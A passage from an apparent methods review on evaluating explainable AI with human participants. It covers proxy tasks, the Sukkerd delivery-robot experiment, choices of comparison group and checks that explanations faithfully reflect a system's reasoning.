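The next choice is the share of bad decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people 24 plates of food and had a simulated AI judge whether each was high in fat. The AI was wrong on six, so a single answer changes a person's rate of catching errors by 17 percentage points. If it were wrong on 12, a single answer would change the rate by eight. An even split is a sensible default for comparing explanations, because it measures acceptance of good decisions and rejection of bad ones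 equally well. Participants should not know the split, or they may adjust their verdicts to match it. Bad decisions are usually much rarer in real use, so the rates measured in the test may not hold there.

The order of the decisions matters too, since people who see several errors early may become suspicious of everything that follows. Buçinca and colleagues put the errors at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 for everyone, but varied which plates they fell on. Everyone had therefore seen the same number of errors by any given question, and no single plate could determine the result.

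### Explanations that give the answer away

Participants can sometimes answer an item correctly by using a clue that doesn't require understanding the decision. In Towers and colleagues' study, one kind of explanation listed the agent's expected rewards over its next 40 steps. Only the agent whose goal was to die had negative rewards, so participants could identify it from a minus sign alone. They recognised its goal 50.5% of the time but averaged only about 30% on the other three goals, where guessing would have given 25%.

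Some questions rule out useful explanations because the explanation can't give away the answer. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if participants are asked what an agent will do next, the explanation can't mention the next action, even where a real user would want to know it. If they are asked what the agent's goal is, the explanation can't describe the goal. Metzger and colleagues withheld the reward weights from their participants because the weights would have revealed the system's main goal.

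Clues can also come from other parts of the image or from how the researchers made the explanations. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) cropped the score and remaining lives out of their game images because anyone could have used them to see which agent was doing better. Olson and colleagues adjusted the program that generated their explanations specifically for the flawed agent, so that its pictures would show visible changes. The two agents' explanations may therefore have differed for reasons unrelated to the flaw. It is safer to produce all explanations with the same settings. It is also safer to select the moments to explain with a fixed rule, as both teams did.

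When a test asks for a verdict, the tester can guard against wording that gives away the answer by keeping the decision and the explanation the same and changing the priorities. If the robot takes Route A, participants with the cautious profile should approve and those with the easygoing profile should not, so no quirk of wording can lead both groups to the right answer.

### Six questions that a tester can ask

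Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should rely on objective measures, which test what people can do after reading an explanation. Ratings record opinions, which shift with the wording of the question and with who is answering. Researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose. They compare several tasks with right answers, such as predicting an agent's next action, identifying its goal and working out what would have changed its decision. These tasks are clear improvements on ratings, but none of them requires people to judge whether the agent decided well.

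| Question | What a correct answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this decision the best available? | The person's verdict fits the stated priorities | Whether she had a good reason for it |
| Which of two agents is flawed? | She can tell a faulty agent from a sound one | Whether she would have suspected a fault, and which decisions it spoils |
| Which agent suits this purpose? | She can match an agent's habits to an aim | Whether she can judge a single decision |
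| What is the agent's goal? | She can infer what the agent is trying to achieve | Whether that goal is the right one, and whether the decision serves it |
| What will it do next? | She can follow its rule | Whether the rule is any good |
| Why did it fail? | She can find the cause of a known failure | Whether she would have noticed the failure |

### Asking for a verdict

Only the first question directly measures how participants judge the quality of a decision, and Sukkerd and colleagues asked it in their study. Its wording has to match the standard used to set the reference answer. For the easygoing recipient, Route A is not the best route but is acceptable under a regret threshold of $2.50, so the correct answer is no to "Is this the best route?" and yes to "Is this route good enough?"

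If there are only two possible answers, people who guess will be right half the time, and some people will be right for a bad reason. The cautious recipient might reject Route B because she wrongly thinks it is slow. Asking a follow-up question about which route would have been better reveals some of these cases, because anyone who rejects B in favour of C has not understood the tradeoff.

Another approach is to let people make the decision and score the result. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), 131 people explored possible plans with the help of explanations and earned a bonus of up to £5, depending on the value of the best plan they reached. In a version for the robot, recipients would pick a route and be scored by that route's regret, which gives more information than a yes or no. But choosing a route is different from judging one the robot has already chosen. A recipient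 who would have picked Route A may still approve of Route B once the robot has taken it and given a plausible reason.

### Asking which agent is flawed

Olson and colleagues tested whether 60 people without expertise in machine learning could identify the Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Participants played the game for five minutes and watched each agent play a full game. The researchers told them that one agent's sensors were malfunctioning. Participants said which agent they thought was faulty, or that they couldn't tell, and guessed which object the faulty agent could not see.

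Participants then studied 20 screenshots, ten from each agent, with counterfactual explanations, which show changed situations in which the agent would have acted differently. Half the participants saw pictures that a program had generated by slightly changing the original. The other half saw the most similar real moment from a library of 25 million game frames. Participants marked which objects they thought the agent was paying attention to, saw a tally of their answers, and answered the original questions again.

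Among those who saw generated pictures, the number who picked the flawed agent rose from 17 to 27 of 30, and 60% now named the object it could not see, which nobody in the group had done before. Among those who saw real frames, the number who picked the flawed agent fell from 19 to 14 of 30, and the number who couldn't tell rose from two to seven. A drop of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.14), so it is too weak to support Olson and colleagues' conclusion that no explanation is better than a bad one. The difference between the groups at the end is more convincing, since both had the same extra time and the same kind of tally.

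This question has an advantage over asking for verdicts, because exactly one agent is flawed and a person who tends to approve of everything gains nothing by doing so. But participants also know that there is a fault to find, which the robot's recipient does not. And because the two agents scored about equally well, identifying the flawed one did not show that participants could tell which agent made worse decisions. Huber and colleagues add that the task may have been fairly simple, because participants only had to notice which object never changed. In the generated pictures for the flawed agent, the ship never moved.

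### Asking which agent suits a purpose

Huber and colleagues therefore set a harder task. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One was rewarded with the normal game score, which gives the most points for eating blue ghosts, another only for eating power pills, and the third for staying alive. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play. A control group saw only these moments, while two other groups also saw counterfactual pictures, made with Olson and colleagues' method for one group and a new method for the other.

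Participants first picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, scoring up to three points. The 30 people in the control group averaged 0.8 points, the 28 who saw the older kind of counterfactual 1.18, and the 23 who saw the new kind 1.65. Then, for each pair of agents, they chose which one should play on their behalf to score the most points and which to survive the longest. The researchers worked out the right answers from 50 games by each agent, and left out one comparison that was too close to call. No two groups differed significantly on this task.

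The participants who saw the new explanations understood the agents better but were no better at choosing between them. Huber and colleagues think they lacked the knowledge of the game needed to choose well. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will also score higher, but an aggressive agent can score higher by hunting blue ghosts. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers had calculated that they needed 28 people per group to detect a fairly large effect, and the group with the new explanations had fewer.

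This question comes closest to decision quality of all the questions about agents, because the purpose supplies a standard. The result suggests that explaining a system's priorities is not enough on its own. A recipient may learn that the robot gives great weight to avoiding collisions and still not know how many collisions the direct route would cause. Either the explanation or the tester has to give her those figures, or the test will partly measure how much she already knows about robots in corridors.

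### Asking for the agent's goal

Towers and colleagues asked 100 people recruited online which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life. Each participant answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation, and stated their confidence in each answer. After each set of four, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they had understood the agent's goal from the explanation. Guessing would have produced 25% correct answers.

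| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Description and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Only with the video did participants do better than guessing for every goal, and even then they often confused goals that called for similar play. They correctly identified the goal of the agent that ate pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but that of the agent that ate dots only 40.5% of the time. With the heat map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the map led people to the wrong goal because the parts of the screen they thought mattered for a given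 goal differed from those the agent used.

Participants were generally overconfident. They were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers, and only about 38% of those were correct. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy with the video, but less so with the other explanations. People who were very confident after reading the sentence stating the next action did worse than chance. Self-reported understanding and ease did not correlate with accuracy either. People felt they understood the sentence about as well as the video, although they were right little more than half as often with the sentence. They gave the lowest ratings to the rewards chart, which had the second-highest accuracy.

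A tester should also look at which answers people choose, not only how often they are right. With the next-action sentence, participants did well on only one goal, survival, scoring 46.5%. But they chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers and losing a life in only 86, although each was correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe that an agent wants something sensible. If so, the high score for survival partly reflects that preference. The same preference would be a serious problem in a test of decision quality, because it would make people more likely to approve a bad decision.

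Towers and colleagues acknowledge that several participants found the task or the explanations confusing, that there were only four questions per explanation, and that the study didn't check whether people were still paying attention halfway through. Better instructions might well have raised the scores. The gap between how well people thought they understood and how well they did is harder to attribute to these weaknesses, though more careful participants might have shown a smaller gap.

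Even a perfect score at recognising an agent's goals would not show that people can tell whether it decided well. Recognising the goal is useful when the agent's goal is to lose a life, because that is plainly wrong for most purposes. But the person receiving the robot's packages already knows that it is trying to deliver them without hitting anything. She needs to know whether it balanced those goals correctly this time, and two robots with the same goals can balance them very differently.

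### Asking what it will do next

Prediction questions are popular because they are easy to write and the system supplies the right answers. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a study of explanations for teams of agents, used them to compare a new method with an older one. Participants answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations.

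Gyevnar and Towers list several drawbacks of asking people to predict an agent's next action. The action may be easy to guess, or there may be too many possible actions to list. Agents often take hundreds of actions to reach a goal, so knowing the next one reveals little about the larger plan. A more basic problem for testing decision quality is that participants get a point for correctly predicting a mistake, even if they don't recognize it as one.

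Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from prediction carry over to real decisions. They call prediction a proxy task because it stands in for the task people would really do. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would classify a plate of food as containing more than a certain share of fat. In another, 102 people decided for themselves whether the plate exceeded that share, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Each explanation either showed four plates that the AI had identified as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

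People's preferences differed between the two experiments. The AI that showed similar plates was preferred by 62% of those who made predictions, while 63% of those who made decisions with explanations preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, people making decisions reached the right answer only 48% of the time with the ingredient list, which they preferred and trusted more, compared with 63% with similar plates. The prediction experiment did not reveal this difference, since people were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation.

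Buçinca and colleagues think that prediction forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it and go along with the AI. When 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, like the people who had made predictions. Talking through their reasoning may have made them pay attention to explanations they would otherwise have skipped.

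The study is from 2020 and concerns advice about food, not the decisions of an autonomous system. Its experiments also differed in more than the question asked, since the people making predictions already knew the fat content of each plate. The results are still a good reason not to assume that explanations that help people predict a robot will also help them catch its mistakes. Results from a question about quality can also fail to carry over to real work if the test makes people read more carefully than they would on the job.

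### Asking why it failed

Developers and investigators often know that something has gone wrong and want to find the cause. Singh and colleagues asked 70 people to do this for failures by their coffee-making agents. Everyone saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had expected the world to look like. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

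People with the extra pictures found the cause 64.9% of the time, and those without them 26.5% of the time. Both groups took roughly three and a half minutes per failure. This is strong evidence that the pictures helped with diagnosis, although participants could do much of this by comparing the expected world with the real one. It doesn't show whether the pictures would help a developer notice a failure that nobody had pointed out.

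Amitai and colleagues asked participants to identify the trigger that made their spliced highway agents misbehave. The 13 participants had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, a tool with menus for requesting clips of particular situations, such as the car changing lanes. The other five watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important. In the main task, the researchers showed participants two clips of an agent that started trying to hit other cars and told them what the fault was. Participants then had to propose a trigger and check it.

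Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first idea, and four of those got closer to the truth. Of the five people who used the other tool, only one revised their first idea, and made it worse. Three of the five had the right trigger at one point but gave it up for a vaguer one. Thirteen people are too few to show that one tool is better than the other, and a researcher sat with them and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study is more useful as a model for test design. For example, it gave partial credit for naming one of two trigger conditions, which distinguishes people who were close from people who had no idea.

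Metzger and colleagues asked 54 software engineers, mostly students and researchers, eight questions about why the adaptive website was in a certain state, why it had chosen one action over another, and which goal it was pursuing. Participants got 76% right, compared with 21% expected from guessing. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped. An engineer could also answer all eight questions correctly without judging whether the site should have given up revenue to keep its users happy.

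### What rating scales are still good for

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) contains the best-known rating scale for explanations. People rate how much they agree with statements such as that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail and is useful to their goals. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how well people feel they understand, so the scale isn't meant to measure whether they actually do. In a small check, eight volunteers gave good explanations an average of 42.75 points and deliberately sparse, partly incorrect ones an average of 30, so the scale can probably detect obviously poor explanations.

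A tester cannot tell from ratings alone whether explanations improved people's performance, because the two agree in some studies and not in others. Singh and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the explanations that helped them, and the study of agent teams found higher ratings alongside better predictions. But all 60 of Olson and colleagues' participants said the explanations were useful, including the 30 whose accuracy had not improved. In Huber and colleagues' study, the control group saw no explanations and understood the agents least, yet it was significantly more satisfied than the group with the older counterfactuals.

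Trust ratings are even harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues found that people with the extra pictures trusted the system more, and counted this as a success. But the system had failed in all four scenarios those people saw. They may have trusted it more because it helped them find the problem, which would be reasonable, or they may simply have liked that it explained itself.

Ratings are still worth collecting for things only participants can report. Metzger and colleagues learned from them that more than a quarter of the engineers had trouble understanding the dashboard's charts, which would not have been clear from the good task scores alone. Ratings of mental effort can show that people reached the right verdicts only by working harder than they would on an ordinary day. Gyevnar and Towers add that people's opinions affect whether they will adopt a system, and an explanation cannot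 help people catch a bad decision if they don't read it. Participants' confidence in each verdict is also useful if the tester can compare it with whether the verdict was right. General questions about satisfaction and trust should come after the last verdict, so that they do not affect how favourably people judge the remaining decisions.

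## Choosing the explanations and the comparison groups

In the delivery-robot experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, people said whether a plan was the best available, and the researchers scored their answers against known priorities. This makes the experiment a good model for testing decision quality. Its results depend on what the explanation contained and what the comparison group saw instead.

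### How the robot writes its explanation

The robot plans with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states a system can be in, the actions it can take in each state, the probabilities of where each action leads, and the cost of each action. The robot's state includes its location and speed setting. The robot can drive to a neighbouring location or switch between full and half speed. At full speed it may hit something, with a probability that depends on how cluttered the path is. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The framework dates from the 1950s or earlier, and its uses range from inventory management to military planning, according to *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty*.

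The planner produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state. Because collisions are a matter of chance, the planner works with expected values. If the policy prescribes action a in state s, the expected total on attribute i from that state onwards is

Jᵢ(s) = qᵢ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Jᵢ(s′)

The first term is the expected contribution of the next action, such as 0.1 collisions. The second is the expected total after that action, averaged over every state s′ the robot might reach next. At the robot's starting point, the formula gives totals such as Route A's ten minutes and 0.2 expected collisions.

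A program then builds the explanation in four steps:

1. It computes the chosen plan's value on each attribute.
2. For each attribute, it looks for a Pareto-optimal plan that does better on that attribute.
3. It subtracts one plan's values from the other's to find the gains and losses.
4. It fills in a template, in which the robot states what it could improve by following the other plan, what this would make worse, and that the improvement is not worth the loss.

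If no plan does better on an attribute, the robot reports that its value is already the best possible.

Step 2 is an optimisation problem with a limit. In its simplest form, the program finds the plan x that

minimises cost′(x), subject to qᵢ(x) ≤ qᵢ(chosen plan) − δ

Here δ is the smallest improvement worth mentioning, and cost′ is the robot's usual weighted sum with a much smaller weight on attribute i. The limit already guarantees an improvement on that attribute, so the search can mostly optimize the others. Keeping the weight above zero ensures that the result is Pareto-optimal, because any plan that was at least as good on every attribute and better on one would also satisfy the limit and have a lower sum.

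The choice of δ affects which alternative the recipient reads about. When the robot takes Route A for the cautious recipient, an alternative can improve only on travel time, because A already has the fewest expected collisions and private areas. If δ is one minute, the program finds Route D, which saves two minutes but adds 0.25 expected collisions and one private area. If δ is five minutes, it finds Route B, which saves five minutes but adds 0.4 expected collisions and two private areas. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that a very small δ can produce an alternative so similar to the chosen plan that people learn little about the tradeoff. They suggest setting a larger δ and letting the program fall short of it at a penalty, provided that the alternative is still an improvement.

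Standard methods for solving MDPs with limits can return a random mixture, such as taking Route A on 80% of deliveries and Route B on the rest. Sukkerd and colleagues' program excludes mixtures because the robot makes each delivery only once and a single route is easier to describe, so Route D can appear in an explanation even though no set of prices would make the robot choose it.

### The experiment

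Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All had completed more than 50,000 tasks there and passed a test on applying a cost profile. Each participant received one of 16 cost profiles and judged three deliveries that went with it, for a total of 48 test items. The maps all had the same layout, but obstacles and private areas were in different places.

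In half the items, the robot's plan was the best at the participant's prices. In the other half, the robot had planned with randomly drawn weights that did not match those prices. Participants knew that the robot might not share their priorities. They said whether the plan was the best available and rated their confidence from 0 to 4.

Participants also had to work out the total cost of each plan, with a calculator if they wished, and judge an extra plan that was either plainly right or very poor. Seven people failed these checks, which left 99 people and 297 scored answers.

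The 49 people in the comparison group saw the robot's plan on the map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 saw the same information plus an explanation with one to three alternatives, each drawn on the map. The researchers estimated the effects with regression models that accounted for differences in participants' ability and item difficulty.

| | Correctness (log-odds) | Confidence (0 to 4) | Combined score (−4 to 4) |
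|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of receiving explanations | +1.34 | +0.42 | +1.72 |
| Effect of a misaligned plan | −1.01 | −0.01 | −1.10 |

The combined score is the confidence rating, made negative if the answer is wrong, so a person who is certain and wrong scores −4.

The coefficient of 1.34 means that explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by about 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. In their discussion, Sukkerd and colleagues misread this as people with explanations being 3.8 times more likely to be correct. Someone who is right half the time without an explanation cannot become 3.8 times as likely to be right. The effect is still large, since even an effect at the lower end of the interval would double the odds.

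The odds of a correct answer for misaligned plans were about 0.36 times the odds for aligned plans, but people's confidence did not detectably differ between the two (p = 0.89). Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points, which seems reasonable because they also raised accuracy.

If the explanations had merely persuaded people to approve, they would have improved answers about good plans and worsened answers about bad ones. Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether the explanations' effect differed between good and bad plans and found no significant difference. This is some evidence against mere persuasion, but 297 answers are too few to rule out a moderate difference. They then left this difference out of their final model, so the figure of 3.8 is based on the assumption that explanations helped equally with both kinds of plan. A new test should report results for good and bad plans separately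 and ask each person for more than three verdicts, since three are too few to measure anyone's general tendency to approve.

### What else could explain the improvement

The explanations listed the alternatives with their gains and losses, and gave the robot's reason for rejecting them. The list alone may have been enough to help. Suppose the robot takes Route A for the easygoing recipient, and explains that Route B would save five minutes but add 0.4 expected collisions and two private areas. To her, the time saved is worth $5 and the drawbacks cost $3, so she correctly concludes that A was the wrong choice for her. She can work this out without considering how the robot weighs time, collisions and privacy.

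Without the list, she would have to find Route B on the map, estimate its values and add up its cost. *A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning* (Nilsson, 2023) uses the same three attributes and notes that even a small map requires many minor calculations, so mistakes are likely. With dozens of locations, finding the best path by hand is nearly impossible. The explanations may therefore have helped people with searching and arithmetic more than with understanding.

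That weakens Sukkerd and colleagues' assumption that a correct verdict shows how well someone understands the robot's reasoning, though it is no drawback for a recipient who only wants the right verdict. It also matters to a designer, because a plain table of alternatives might work just as well as a written explanation.

The participants' preferences were also unusually precise. A recipient who doesn't know whether avoiding a collision is worth $5 or $10 to her cannot work out by multiplication whether the system decided well. We can't tell from an experiment that assigns preferences whether explanations would help her less than they helped the participants, or help her more by showing her a choice she had not considered.

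The explanation also ends with an argument for the robot's choice, which is that the improvement is not worth the loss. This is true by the robot's weights but can be false by the recipient's. Although accuracy rose, the argument may have persuaded some people to approve bad plans. A tester could check by omitting it for one group, or by replacing it with a question about whether five minutes are worth 0.4 collisions and two more private areas.

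Every explanation was truthful. The program took its figures from the model the robot had used to plan, and that model matched the map. When a plan was misaligned, the explanation gave the robot's actual reasons, which did not match the participant's priorities. The experiment therefore shows that people can use truthful explanations to tell when a robot has the wrong priorities. It did not test how they would respond to false figures or invented reasons.

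### What each comparison group isolates

*Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such experiments, treats three features of explanations as separate variables: whether people get an explanation, how much information it contains, and how well it matches the system's actual reasoning. Comparing one explanation with none changes all three at once, but adding more groups can separate their effects.

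| Group | What participants read | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The robot took Route A. | How well people judge unaided |
| Same facts without reasons | A table of the time, expected collisions and private areas for Routes A and B | Compared with no explanation, the value of the information |
| Empty explanation | The robot took Route A because it was the best route for this delivery. | Compared with no explanation, the effect of getting any explanation at all |
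| Faithful explanation | Route B would have saved five minutes but added 0.4 expected collisions and two private areas, which was not worth it. | Compared with the same facts, the value of the stated reasons; compared with an empty explanation, the value of the content |
| Misleading explanation | The same text, but with 1.4 expected collisions instead of 0.4 | Compared with a faithful explanation, how far false content changes verdicts |

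**No explanation** is the usual baseline. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the difference in average accuracy between people who have it and people who don't. It applies this measure to two earlier experiments where people had to spot fake hotel reviews or judge whether a text was positive or negative. The tasks differed greatly in how much explanations could add to what people could do alone. The same explanation can therefore look valuable or useless, depending on how hard the items are without it.

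A comparison group that is told only the decision can also be too easy to beat. Someone who reads only that the robot took Route A has almost nothing to judge by, so nearly any information will help. Sukkerd and colleagues avoided this by giving their comparison group the chosen plan's values. But the group did not see the alternatives' values, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of that extra information from the benefit of the reasons.

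A group given **the same facts without reasons** would separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the facts. This group should see every figure that appears in the explanation, including those for the alternatives, in a form that is just as easy to read. If it judges the robot's decisions as accurately as the group that reads the explanations, the reasons added nothing to accuracy. If it judges them more accurately, the reasons may have made people's judgments worse.

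**An empty explanation** looks like an explanation but adds no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used such explanations in a study of 189 people who chose the best age for fictional Americans to claim their state pension. After each practice case, one group saw only the right answer. Another also read an empty explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". A third read a useful one, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without help.

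The average error on the test was 2.52 years with useful explanations, 2.87 with none and 3.05 with empty ones. People with useful explanations clearly did better than those with empty ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over people with no explanation was less certain. The difference in error size was not significant (p = 0.07), but the difference in the bonuses people earned for accuracy was (p = 0.04). The choice of comparison group therefore affected how convincing the result looked. People were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty.

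In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied why explanations of energy forecasts made the language models that read them more confident but no more accurate. They tested an empty explanation, one that tells the reader nothing, and found that the extra confidence came from the presence of text, not its content. This may not hold for people. An empty explanation should be about as long as the real one. Text reused from another delivery would be about the right length, but its figures would be wrong and might mislead people, so a vague passage is safer.

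**A misleading explanation** shows whether people check what they read. In the table's example, the extra collision makes Route B look $3 worse than A to the easygoing recipient, when it is $2 better. If she believes the explanation, she will approve a bad decision even with perfect arithmetic. To find out whether she could have caught the error, the tester must give her a way to check it, such as a map with the obstacles marked. Shymanski and colleagues consider false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline, and they are unsuitable for measuring how much a good explanation helps, since doing better than a false one proves little. A tester does need them to find out whether explanations can make people accept bad decisions.

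Each participant should normally be in only one group, because someone who has seen a list of alternatives may start looking for alternatives on later items, even when no list is shown. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) therefore randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions, including one that showed an AI's answers to science problems without any explanation.

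Splitting about 100 people, the number in Sukkerd and colleagues' study, into five groups would leave about 20 in each, but Huber and colleagues calculated that they needed 28 per group to detect even a fairly large effect. A tester who can recruit enough people for only three groups could reasonably give one group the same facts, one a faithful explanation and one a misleading explanation. A small pilot without explanations, which *Explanations are a Means to an End* also recommends, can then show how hard the items are unaided.

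### Which alternative the explanation names

Sukkerd and colleagues' program uses the robot's weights to pick the alternatives it presents, but those weights are wrong when a plan is misaligned. A truthful explanation can therefore leave out the option the recipient most needs to know about.

For example, suppose the robot uses the easygoing recipient's prices to choose Route B for the cautious recipient, and Route D has 0.55 expected collisions instead of 0.45. If the program accepts any improvement, it finds D both when it searches for fewer collisions and when it searches for fewer private areas. The cautious recipient checks D against her own prices and finds that it costs $17.50, while B costs $17. If she trusts the list, she approves B. But Route A, which the explanation didn't include, would have cost her $14. The program would have found A if it had required a reduction of at least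 0.1 expected collisions.

Testers should record whether each explanation names an option that is better, by the participant's standard, than the one the system chose. Participants can catch the mistake by checking the named options if a better one is among them, but otherwise they have to look further. A test that mixes the two kinds of item without recording which is which will hide this difference.

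An explanation can also compare the decision with an alternative that the recipient wasn't asking about. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of choosing the alternative. In the experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, a retired woman of 62 who wanted more muscle and flexibility, the AI suggested pilates. One group read why pilates was better than resistance training, which many people were expected to pick, according to a model of ordinary people's choices. A second group read a comparison with a randomly chosen exercise, and a third read a comparison with the exercise they had just chosen. A fourth group received an explanation without a comparison, and a fifth received no AI help.

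Comparisons with the predicted choice improved people's skill at the task significantly more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. They also seemed to work better than comparisons with a random exercise, but that difference was only marginally significant. Comparisons with the participant's own choice taught people about as much as those with the predicted choice, but people felt less competent and less in control.

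Test items can usefully copy the way Buçinca and colleagues designed their AI's wrong suggestions. They wanted mistakes that were not obvious, so when the AI had to be wrong, it suggested the exercise that their model predicted people would wrongly choose. The explanation then compared that exercise with the next most likely wrong choice. Neither was correct, so a participant who considered only those two could not find the right answer. A robot that defends Route C by comparing it with an even worse route would also test whether participants consider other options.

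### Checking that an explanation is faithful

A tester who compares faithful explanations with misleading ones has to know which are which. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) provides a short form for recording what a system can explain and how. The assessor rates the reliability of the explanations as low or high and records the steps taken to ensure it.

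The most reliable method is to generate the explanation from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what the system did and which factors it considered. The other method is to build a separate model that imitates the system and explain that model instead. The model's reasons may differ from the system's, so developers have to test how well they match.

The delivery robot's explanations rate highly by this standard because they come from the planner's own figures and weights. They are slightly inaccurate in describing the robot as having decided against the alternative, because the program searches for that alternative only after the planner has chosen a plan. The stated reason still holds, since the alternative scores no better under the robot's weights.

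Winikoff and colleagues filled in the form for six systems, and their results show that a system can give fluent explanations that don't reflect its actual reasons. They asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for visitors to a city, and it answered many kinds of question about its recommendations. But the researchers found no information about steps to ensure that its answers reflected its actual reasons. Developers could recover the real reasons of a service robot's planner from its log, but they had to put the explanations together by hand.

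An assessor can ask the developers how the system produces its explanations, or can test the explanations directly. One test is to look for two situations in which the system acts differently even though every feature mentioned in its first explanation is the same in both. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries, and each route's travel time, expected collisions and private areas are the same both times. It takes Route A on the first delivery, citing collisions and private areas, but Route B on the second. Something the explanation left out, perhaps a low battery, must have made the difference.

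Another test is to change the factor the explanation cites and see whether the decision changes. If the robot uses the cautious recipient's weights, it should switch from A to B once B's expected collisions fall below 0.3. If it still takes A when B has no expected collisions, collisions were not what kept it from taking B. A switch is weaker evidence, because it shows that collisions matter but the explanation could still omit other factors that affect the decision.

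When the scoresheet was published, only its developers had used it, and its choice between low and high is coarse. Testers should check that each explanation they intend to use is faithful, because a method that is usually faithful may fail on the unusual cases that make good test items.

An explanation can accurately reflect why a system acted and still contain a false claim. A robot with an outdated map may report that it avoided Route B because it expected 0.6 collisions there. That may be why it avoided B, even though the corridor is clear. Another robot might report the correct figure but avoid B for a different reason. A reader can catch the first error by looking down the corridor, but she may not notice the second unless she sees many decisions. A tester who uses misleading explanations should therefore decide which error to create, and should not treat the two as equivalent when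 reporting results.

### Why other studies found smaller benefits

Winikoff's study of a pancake robot and a rescue drone also compared explanations with no explanation, but found no clear overall benefit. Its explanations list the beliefs, goals and preferences that led to an action. In one of Winikoff's examples, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation contains six items, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two items remain, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

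Neither full nor contrastive explanations significantly increased trust compared with no explanation, and neither made people more likely to believe that the system had acted correctly. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations, which lowered this belief in two scenarios, were too long or complex. He also cites an earlier study in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the explanations told people what they already knew.

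These results are compatible with Sukkerd and colleagues'. Everyone in Winikoff's study read a description of the situation and of what the system did, which often gave them enough to see why the action made sense. The delivery robot's explanations, by contrast, contained alternatives that people would have struggled to find on their own. Winikoff's systems also always behaved sensibly, so people had no bad decisions to catch.

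Winikoff's data selection also calls for some caution. Of the 161 people who responded, Winikoff excluded 30 who failed attention checks and another 27 whose short and long trust ratings for the same system disagreed. Removing careless answers is sensible, but trust was also an outcome the study measured. If one kind of explanation made people's trust less settled, the second exclusion would have removed more people from that group.

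In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues measured what people could achieve with explanations. Participants had to fit as many valuable goals as possible into a plan for a parent's busy afternoon, a fleet of delivery trucks or a Mars rover. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, and better plans earned a larger bonus. Half the participants could ask why a plan did not meet a particular goal. The answer named what they would have to give up. For example, going shopping before sports would mean missing a child's music lesson.

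Each task had 40 participants, many of whom did more than one task. Those who could ask questions tended to find better plans. This advantage was clearest in the task about the parent's afternoon and smaller in the truck and rover tasks. The researchers think the truck task was somewhat too easy without explanations and the rover task was too hard even with them.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the explanations. The researchers removed 11 of the 50 people who could ask questions because they never asked any. They removed only two of the 36 people in the other group, for not completing the task properly. People who ignore a tool may also make less effort, and similar people in the other group stayed in the analysis. Comparing everyone who had the tool with everyone who did not would have been fairer, even if it made the explanations look less effective. It would also be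 closer to real use, since some recipients will never read the robot's explanations.

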